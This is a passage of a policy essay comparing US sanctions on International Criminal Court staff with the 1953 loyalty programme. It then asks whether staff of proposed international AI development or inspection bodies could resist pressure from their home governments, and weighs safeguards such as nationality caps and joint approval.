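The European Union could do more by using its 1996 blocking statute, which lets it forbid people and companies in the EU to comply with foreign sanctions that it lists. The European Commission had not listed Executive Order 14203 by 9 October, and on 3 November Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, was still urging it to act before the American licence expires. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option". Listing the order would mainly protect European staff, by making it harder for their banks to drop them. It could make things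 worse for Americans in The Hague, because the statute also applies to foreigners who work in the EU. They might then break European law if they resigned to obey the sanctions, and American law if they stayed.

The court's own criminal law is not much use either. Article 70 of the Rome Statute makes it an offence to intimidate or retaliate against the court's officials, punishable by up to five years in prison. DAWN wants the prosecutor to charge Trump and Rubio under it, but no American government would surrender them, and a prosecution would confirm Washington's complaint that the court threatens Americans. The challenge to the sanctions was still awaiting a ruling on 5 November, according to Balouziyeh (2026), in *[R]evolution or Devolution for International Criminal Justice?*. The United States is not known to have prosecuted any of its citizens for working at the court.

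### Why the court's immunities do not help

ICC officials have immunity for their official acts under the Rome Statute, a separate agreement on privileges and immunities, and a treaty with the Netherlands as host state. None of these binds the United States, because a treaty binds only the states that have accepted it. The Clinton administration signed the Rome Statute in December 2000, but the Bush administration announced in 2002 that the United States would not become a party. An American statute grants immunity to international organizations that the United States takes part in and the president has designated, but the ICC is not one of them.

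The ICC has claimed objective personality, meaning that it exists as a legal person even for states that never joined. It relied on the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion that the UN has this status. EJIL: Talk! calls the comparison "somewhat daring", since the creation of the ICC was not an event on the scale of the UN Charter. Even if the ICC is right, the claim does little for its American staff, because a state can accept that an organization exists without owing its employees protection from the criminal law.

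Americans at the UN have stronger formal protection, because the United States is a party to the Charter and the 1946 Convention. If it charged one of them over an official report, it would violate both. It still sanctioned Albanese, who is an expert on mission under the Convention. The government can argue that freezing property is not the "legal process" from which experts are immune, and no international court has ruled on the point.

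### Comparison with the order of 1953

Executive Orders 10422 and 14203, issued 72 years apart, both put American employees of international organizations under pressure from their own government, but by very different means.

| | Executive Order 10422 (1953) | Executive Order 14203 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty to the United States | Providing a service to a sanctioned person or body, or receiving one |
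| Target | Americans working for, or applying to, the UN and other organizations the United States belonged to | Any American who deals with listed people and, from October 2026, with the ICC itself |
| Penalty | An adverse report to the employer, which could cost the person the job | Up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million |
| Remedy | A hearing before the Loyalty Board, compensation from a tribunal after dismissal, and eventually a ruling in *Hinton* against the whole programme | A licence from the Treasury, or an injunction that protects only the people who sue |

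The new standard is clearer than the old one because nobody has to guess what an official's friendships reveal about his loyalty. An American can hold any opinion about the ICC without breaking the law. But the new standard is also a more direct attack on independence, because it makes an American's work for the ICC an offense, whereas Peter Duberg could refuse to answer the Loyalty Board and still do his work for UNESCO.

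The penalty under Executive Order 14203 is far heavier than in the earlier cases. The Senate's failed 1953 bill set a maximum of five years in prison, and Mussolini's 1927 law a maximum of one. Both measures were aimed at people who took or kept a post without permission. The order did not do this at first, but it has had much the same effect since the court was listed.

The remedies differ because the organizations have taken different sides. In the 1950s the UN and UNESCO dismissed the American staff, so a tribunal could hold the employer responsible and order it to pay. The ICC wants to keep its American staff. If one of them resigns out of fear, the court has done nothing wrong and owes no compensation. The ILO Tribunal, which hears the court's staff disputes, has no power over the United States, so only an American judge can deal with the cause, Trump's order. American judges have acted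 much faster than in the last century. Furman ruled less than six months after Trump signed his order, whereas Truman's had been signed 31 years before an appeals court ruled against it.

There is no sign that the United States has revived the loyalty investigations. The nearest thing was a 36-question form that the American budget office sent to UN aid agencies and other humanitarian groups receiving US funding, as the BBC reported in March 2025. The office asked whether they worked with communist or socialist parties, or with anyone holding anti-American beliefs, but it did not ask them to report on their American employees.

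## Whether the staff of an international AI body could resist

No international organization yet builds advanced AI or inspects the companies that do. Researchers have proposed bodies of both kinds, and the UN has set up a small scientific panel. The proposals cover computer chips and voting shares in much more detail than staffing.

### Proposals for a joint developer

A joint developer would be a project in which several governments build the most capable AI together, usually while banning everyone else from doing so. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses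 would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Those choosing staff would consider expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, a spread of nationalities.

These rules protect the facility from its staff, but the paper includes no safeguards for staff against pressure from governments, such as an oath, immunity or a rule on secondment. Some of its rules would even strengthen a home government's hold over its nationals. An international body has no police files, so much of the background information on candidates would have to come from their own governments, as it did in the American loyalty programme of 1953. *Taking control* (2023), a companion text, likewise calls for "clearances" at a facility that would hire researchers from around the world. The body would have no prisons, so some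 state would have to enforce the secrecy agreements.

The non-compete clause is the most worrying, because the proposal also bans advanced AI work everywhere else. A scientist who left the facility would have nowhere to practise his profession. A home government that offered him a post or a pension would have a great deal of influence over him, much as Moscow had over its officials at the UN.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note that its author calls work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note models the project on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions, and the project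 would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI.

Neither the note nor its draft treaty has any rules on staff. Most of the people who built the AI would be company employees with no international oath or immunity, so their governments could put pressure on them through ordinary law. The author even lists control over nationals as a bargaining tool. Other countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on AI projects based in the United States unless it shares control.

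### Proposals for an inspectorate

An inspectorate would check that states and companies kept to agreed limits, and would build nothing itself. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which a Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips and supervise training. A Director-General would run the body under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

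The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could recall him or her. The article that creates these bodies specifies no grounds for recall and provides no right to a hearing, although the ILO Tribunal had held in José Bustani's case that member states could not remove the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate at will. The article also does not forbid the staff to take instructions from governments.

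The draft gives inspectors no independence from their governments. Training a model with more than 10²² computing operations, about one four-hundredth of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, would require written approval from on-site inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", and either side could refuse. The two countries would also supply auditors and interview researchers. The Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned to both countries, unfiltered.

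This resembles Sir Maurice Hankey's 1919 plan for national secretaries, which makes more sense here than it did at the League. An American inspector who openly works for Washington deceives nobody, and his Chinese colleague is there to watch him. The two most powerful governments would also have no reason to press their nationals for the body's files, since they would receive the files anyway. But the draft does little to protect an Indian or French engineer on the permanent staff, whose government would not receive the files and might want them.

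Whistleblowers would receive much better protection. The parties would have to offer asylum and safe transit to people who report violations, and to their families, and could not retaliate through prosecution, imprisonment or limits on movement. An official who reported that his government had told him to falsify a declaration would presumably qualify, but one who reported being told to resign probably would not, because resigning would not violate the agreement.

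### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel already exists, but its work is far more modest. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve for three years "in their personal capacity" and summarize published research on non-military AI. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence.

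The panel's terms do not mention immunity or instructions from governments. Its members are probably experts on mission under the International Court's reasoning in Dumitru Mazilu's case, with functional immunity even at home. But the UN's information centre in Washington says some of them come from governments, and serving "in a personal capacity" does not change who pays their salaries. A government would gain little from pressing them, since the panel works from published research and its conclusions are not binding.

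The United States objected even to this. The Inquirer quotes the US representative as saying that the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. A body with inspectors or secret models would face far stronger objections.

### How an AI body differs from a UN office

The UN can usually replace a translator or a statistician, but an AI body would have few people to choose from. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop an advanced model with a huge computing budget.

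These people are also concentrated in a few countries. Scher and colleagues reached their estimate by counting the contributors whom six developers had named in technical papers and announcements, 2,708 in all. About 80 per cent worked for three American companies (OpenAI, Google and Meta) and the other 20 per cent for three Chinese ones. The count is by employer, and American companies hire many foreigners, so it does not show nationality. Still, it suggests that two governments would have some leverage over most of the candidates, through either citizenship or residence.

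The staff's knowledge has both military and commercial value. A government might want it for its armed forces or for a company it favours, and the company could later reward the official with a job. A UN official who leaks a draft report causes embarrassment, and the UN can correct a biased report. Leaks of trained models or training methods can't be reversed, and they are easy to make. Anyone with access to a model can copy its weights, the numbers that make it up, and an expert can explain an important training method in one conversation.

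### What a government might demand

A government seeking information needs only one official to give in once. The official can carry on working normally, so colleagues would see nothing unusual, and China's National Intelligence Law would require a Chinese official to keep the request secret. A joint developer has more to lose from a leak than an inspectorate does, because it holds complete models, but inspectors would also see other countries' training code and data.

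A government could also ask its national to slow the work down or skew it. An inspector might approve training that breaks the limits, or keep finding fault with a rival country's laboratory. A scientist might make a safety test too easy. Colleagues have a better chance of catching this, because they can repeat a test or read the same code. Delay is harder to prove, since an honest inspector may also ask for more time. But the official has to keep up the deception for months, and could stop or report it at each new decision.

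The demand that an official leave is the easiest to enforce. A government can recall an employee on loan or make it a crime to stay, as the United States in effect did to Americans at the International Criminal Court. But everyone can see this, and the government loses whatever influence it had through the person. It may accept that loss if it wants to cripple the organization.

### Laws that already steer AI workers

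Governments have used all these powers on people who work on AI or the chips it needs, though not yet on international officials. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also required American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they supplied no American goods.

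ASML, a Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, immediately told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. Americans working for Chinese chipmakers, some of them senior executives born in China, had to get a licence, stop the restricted work or give up their American citizenship or permanent residency. A year later the Commerce Department exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States and many allied countries. The department could empty posts at a foreign employer within days by requiring a licence for ordinary engineering work, without accusing anyone of disloyalty or threatening anyone individually.

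In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic, an American laboratory, to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). A senior official told Lawrence that the company had lost the government's trust through its "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The models came back on 1 July, according to a later account in Lawfare.

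This order concerned a company's products, but the same body of law could divide an international staff. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Forethought's project would put half its computing power in the United States, so the Commerce Department could require licences before the project's German or Japanese scientists saw their own organization's work, while their American colleagues would need none. A government that could exclude foreign staff in this way would not need to pressure its own nationals.

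Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that China now required some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad (carried in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their travel plans. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but extending this to private companies was unusual. Officials chose whom to restrict by how important they judged each person to be, not just by rank or employer.

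In September the restrictions expanded to include family members. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the Taiwanese site Newtalk's summary of a second Bloomberg report, the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives now need approval for even a short trip. The ban is not total, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone on the list. Both Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed sources, and China's industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment on the first.

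Under newly published border rules, China's authorities have been able since 15 September to stop citizens from leaving if they have endangered industrial or technological security by breaking the rules on exporting technology, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after returning home. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers.

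A Chinese AI specialist could therefore probably not join a body in Geneva or Singapore unless Beijing let him travel. If he went and discussed Chinese training methods with colleagues as part of his job, the authorities might treat that as an illegal export and keep him from leaving again after a visit home.

### Which safeguards would help

An AI body could give its staff several kinds of protection. Each deals with some pressures and leaves others.

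| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career contracts | Threats over renewal or the next job | Prosecution, passports, relatives | Skills go out of date, and weak staff are hard to remove |
| No secondment to sensitive posts | Recall and pay from home | Nationals hired directly who still obey | Experts whom only governments employ |
| Nationality cap per team | One state controlling a joint decision | Leaks and mass resignations | Heavy demands on staff from smaller states |
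| Joint approval | One official acting alone | Leaks and obstruction | Delay |
| Residence and pension independent of the home state | Exile or poverty as a threat | Relatives who stay behind | Money, and a host state willing to help |
| Family relocation | Threats to a spouse or children | Parents, brothers and sisters | Disrupted careers and schooling |
| Duty to report pressure | Pressure that depends on silence | Officials too frightened to speak | Secure channels, and the risk of false reports |
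| Treaty bar on home-state penalties | Open laws and sanctions against staff | Secret threats and pretexts | Power that states may refuse to give up |

The evidence for career contracts is fairly good, since only the Americans with permanent posts won their cases against the UN in 1953. But AI changes much faster than most UN work, and a specialist hired for life could be out of date in five years. A single long term, followed by a pension large enough to live on, might work better. If the body also forbade former staff to work on similar projects, it would have to pay them for as long as the ban lasted, because otherwise their home government might be the only employer left to them.

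An international AI body should find it easier than UNMOVIC did to keep seconded staff out of sensitive posts, because UNMOVIC needed weapons experts whom governments had trained, while many AI specialists work for companies. But a scientist on leave from a company has the same divided interests as one on leave from a ministry, especially if the company depends on government contracts. The UN panel addresses this by allowing no more than two members per affiliation, and an AI body should do the same.

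Residence and family relocation have to be arranged before any trouble starts. The asylum in Scher and colleagues' draft would help a whistleblower who is already abroad with his family, but it would help much less if his wife and children needed Beijing's permission to join him. An AI body could withhold sensitive posts until a candidate's immediate family had moved. This would be unfair to candidates whose governments would not let their families leave, and it would let those governments block appointments. It would still be safer than giving access to secret models to someone whose children the government could keep at home. Officials' parents would remain exposed in any case, since few officials could bring their whole family.

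A duty to report pressure lets an official tell an agent from home that he must report the conversation. Frightened people may still not report, and those who want to need a safe way to do it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a government may watch potential whistleblowers on video or tamper with their computers, and recommend visits in person to a building that the inspectors have secured. Sending every employee there would hide who had reported something. This would be impractical for a company with 100,000 staff, but a body of a few hundred people could do it every month. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend that inspectors interview AI workers in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

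Reporting also fails if the executive head does nothing, as Sir Eric Drummond did when he learned of Rocca's trouble in 1927. The rules should therefore require the head to take each credible report to the other member states within a fixed time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a national project, combines protected channels for staff with an expert board that has legal power to overrule the leadership. An international body could have such a board receive complaints about its head.

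A treaty could go further than Article 100 of the UN Charter by expressly forbidding governments to punish their nationals for official work. A useful clause would name prosecution, sanctions, travel bans and measures against relatives, and would let a court decide disputes. It would also need a penalty for violations, such as losing votes or access to the project's models.

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, but it could easily fail. Complaints would go to the Executive Council, which can act only if all its members agree. If the United States or China retaliated against a whistleblower, it could block any finding against itself.

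Another approach is to limit what the staff know. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could examine sensitive data and release only a harmless result, such as whether a model had passed a test. Inspectors would then have fewer secrets to betray. Somebody would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the system, and a government could pressure that person instead.

### A worked example of joint approval

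Suppose a joint developer authorizes 20 people to unlock its most dangerous model. A computer picks three of them at random for each request, and all three must approve. Six of the 20 come from one state, and all six would obey its government. These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that all six would obey is deliberately pessimistic.

There are 1,140 possible teams of three:

| Members from the state with six nationals | Possible teams | Share of draws |
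|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 31.9% |
| One | 546 | 47.9% |
| Two | 210 | 18.4% |
| Three | 20 | 1.8% |

The government controls the whole team in 1.8 per cent of draws, and at least two of its three members in 20 per cent (230 of 1,140). The government can also wait for a draw that gives it the whole team. If the body made 50 draws a year, there would be about a 59 per cent chance each year that at least one team came entirely from that state.

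A cap of one person per state in each team removes both risks. It does much less to prevent obstruction, because one member can block a decision that must be unanimous. Assuming that the other 14 people all come from different states, the cap lowers the share of teams with at least one of the six only from 68 to 60 per cent.

The body could let two members out of three decide. Combined with the cap, this would prevent any one state from forcing or blocking an approval. But two governments acting together could then unlock the model, whereas under the unanimous rule they would need a third.

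The cap also does not help if the government recalls all six of its nationals. The body then loses 30 per cent of its authorized staff at once, and perhaps all of its experts on some subject. If the specialists come from only three states, the cap can make things worse. Suppose nine come from one state, eight from another and three from a third. Every team then needs one of the last three people, which makes them obvious targets for pressure. If their government recalled them, the body could not form a valid team. To prevent this, it would need a limit on each state's share of the total authorized staff, and trained reserves from more countries.

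### Could they resist?

The best reason for optimism is that an AI body could make many demands impossible for its staff to satisfy. Forethought's proposal would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the members agreed. The arrangement is meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project, but it would also protect the staff, because a government gains little by threatening a scientist who cannot deliver what it wants.

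AI specialists are also in a much stronger position than most of the people in earlier cases. Other countries and companies want to hire them, and some could afford to lose a pension. Yakimetz had to plead with the UN to keep him for another year, while a leading AI researcher who broke with his government could probably choose between several offers, as long as the treaty did not ban the work elsewhere. Some governments would also avoid pressuring inspectors out of self-interest. The United States and China would each join an inspectorate mainly to be sure that the other was not cheating. If either was caught corrupting the inspectors, it would lose that assurance and might restart the race it had joined the treaty to stop.

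One reason to doubt that staff could resist is that their home governments would have a strong motive to pressure them. Rocca got into trouble merely for visiting an exile, and a government that believed AI would decide the next war would have far more at stake. It would also have well-tested ways to apply pressure, since the two leading AI powers already restrict where specialists may work, what they may share and whether their families may travel.

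The longer an official serves, the more chances the government also has to obtain a secret, and he has to refuse every request because a single disclosure is enough. Tribunals took years to help Duberg and Bustani, and could then offer them only money. A judgment could not reverse the leak once a foreign army had learned how to train a model.

The pessimists have the better argument about disclosure. It would be reckless to give one person access to a complete model and rely on his oath, however brave he was. The optimists are more persuasive about skewed decisions, because mixed teams and repeated tests make it hard for one compromised official to change the result. Neither argument is much help if a government orders all its nationals to leave. Some might stay if they had residency, money and their families with them, but an AI body should plan to keep working without them.

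### The governments' case for keeping a hold

Governments have a good reason not to give up all control over people who know how to build something very dangerous. Scher and colleagues list several precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever discovered it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American agencies can forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. After the Soviet Union broke up, other governments worried about what its weapons scientists might sell, and in 1994 an international centre opened to keep them employed on peaceful work. An AI scientist who leaves an international project knowing its methods could be at least as dangerous.

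Other member states may want the home government to keep the power to penalize its nationals. An international body can dismiss a scientist who sells a model to a criminal group, but only a state can arrest him. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require every state to penalize its researchers for prohibited AI work. A complete ban on home-state penalties would contradict that duty and might protect the people the treaty was meant to stop.

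The argument is strong for secrets that a specialist learned at home before he joined, and for what he does with dangerous knowledge after he leaves, but weak for his official work. To prevent its national from selling a model, a government does not need to know how he voted on an approval or decide which laboratories he inspects. A treaty could separate national secrets from official work by letting each state list the secrets its nationals must keep, provided it does so before they take up their posts. After that, the body's head would decide whether to lift an official's immunity, and an independent court could review a refusal if the state had evidence of a leak.

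A government could still abuse this arrangement by declaring almost everything its experts know a national secret, leaving them unable to do their jobs. The body would have to be free to reject a candidate whose list of secrets was too long. But with so few specialists to choose from, it would often be tempted to accept the candidate anyway.
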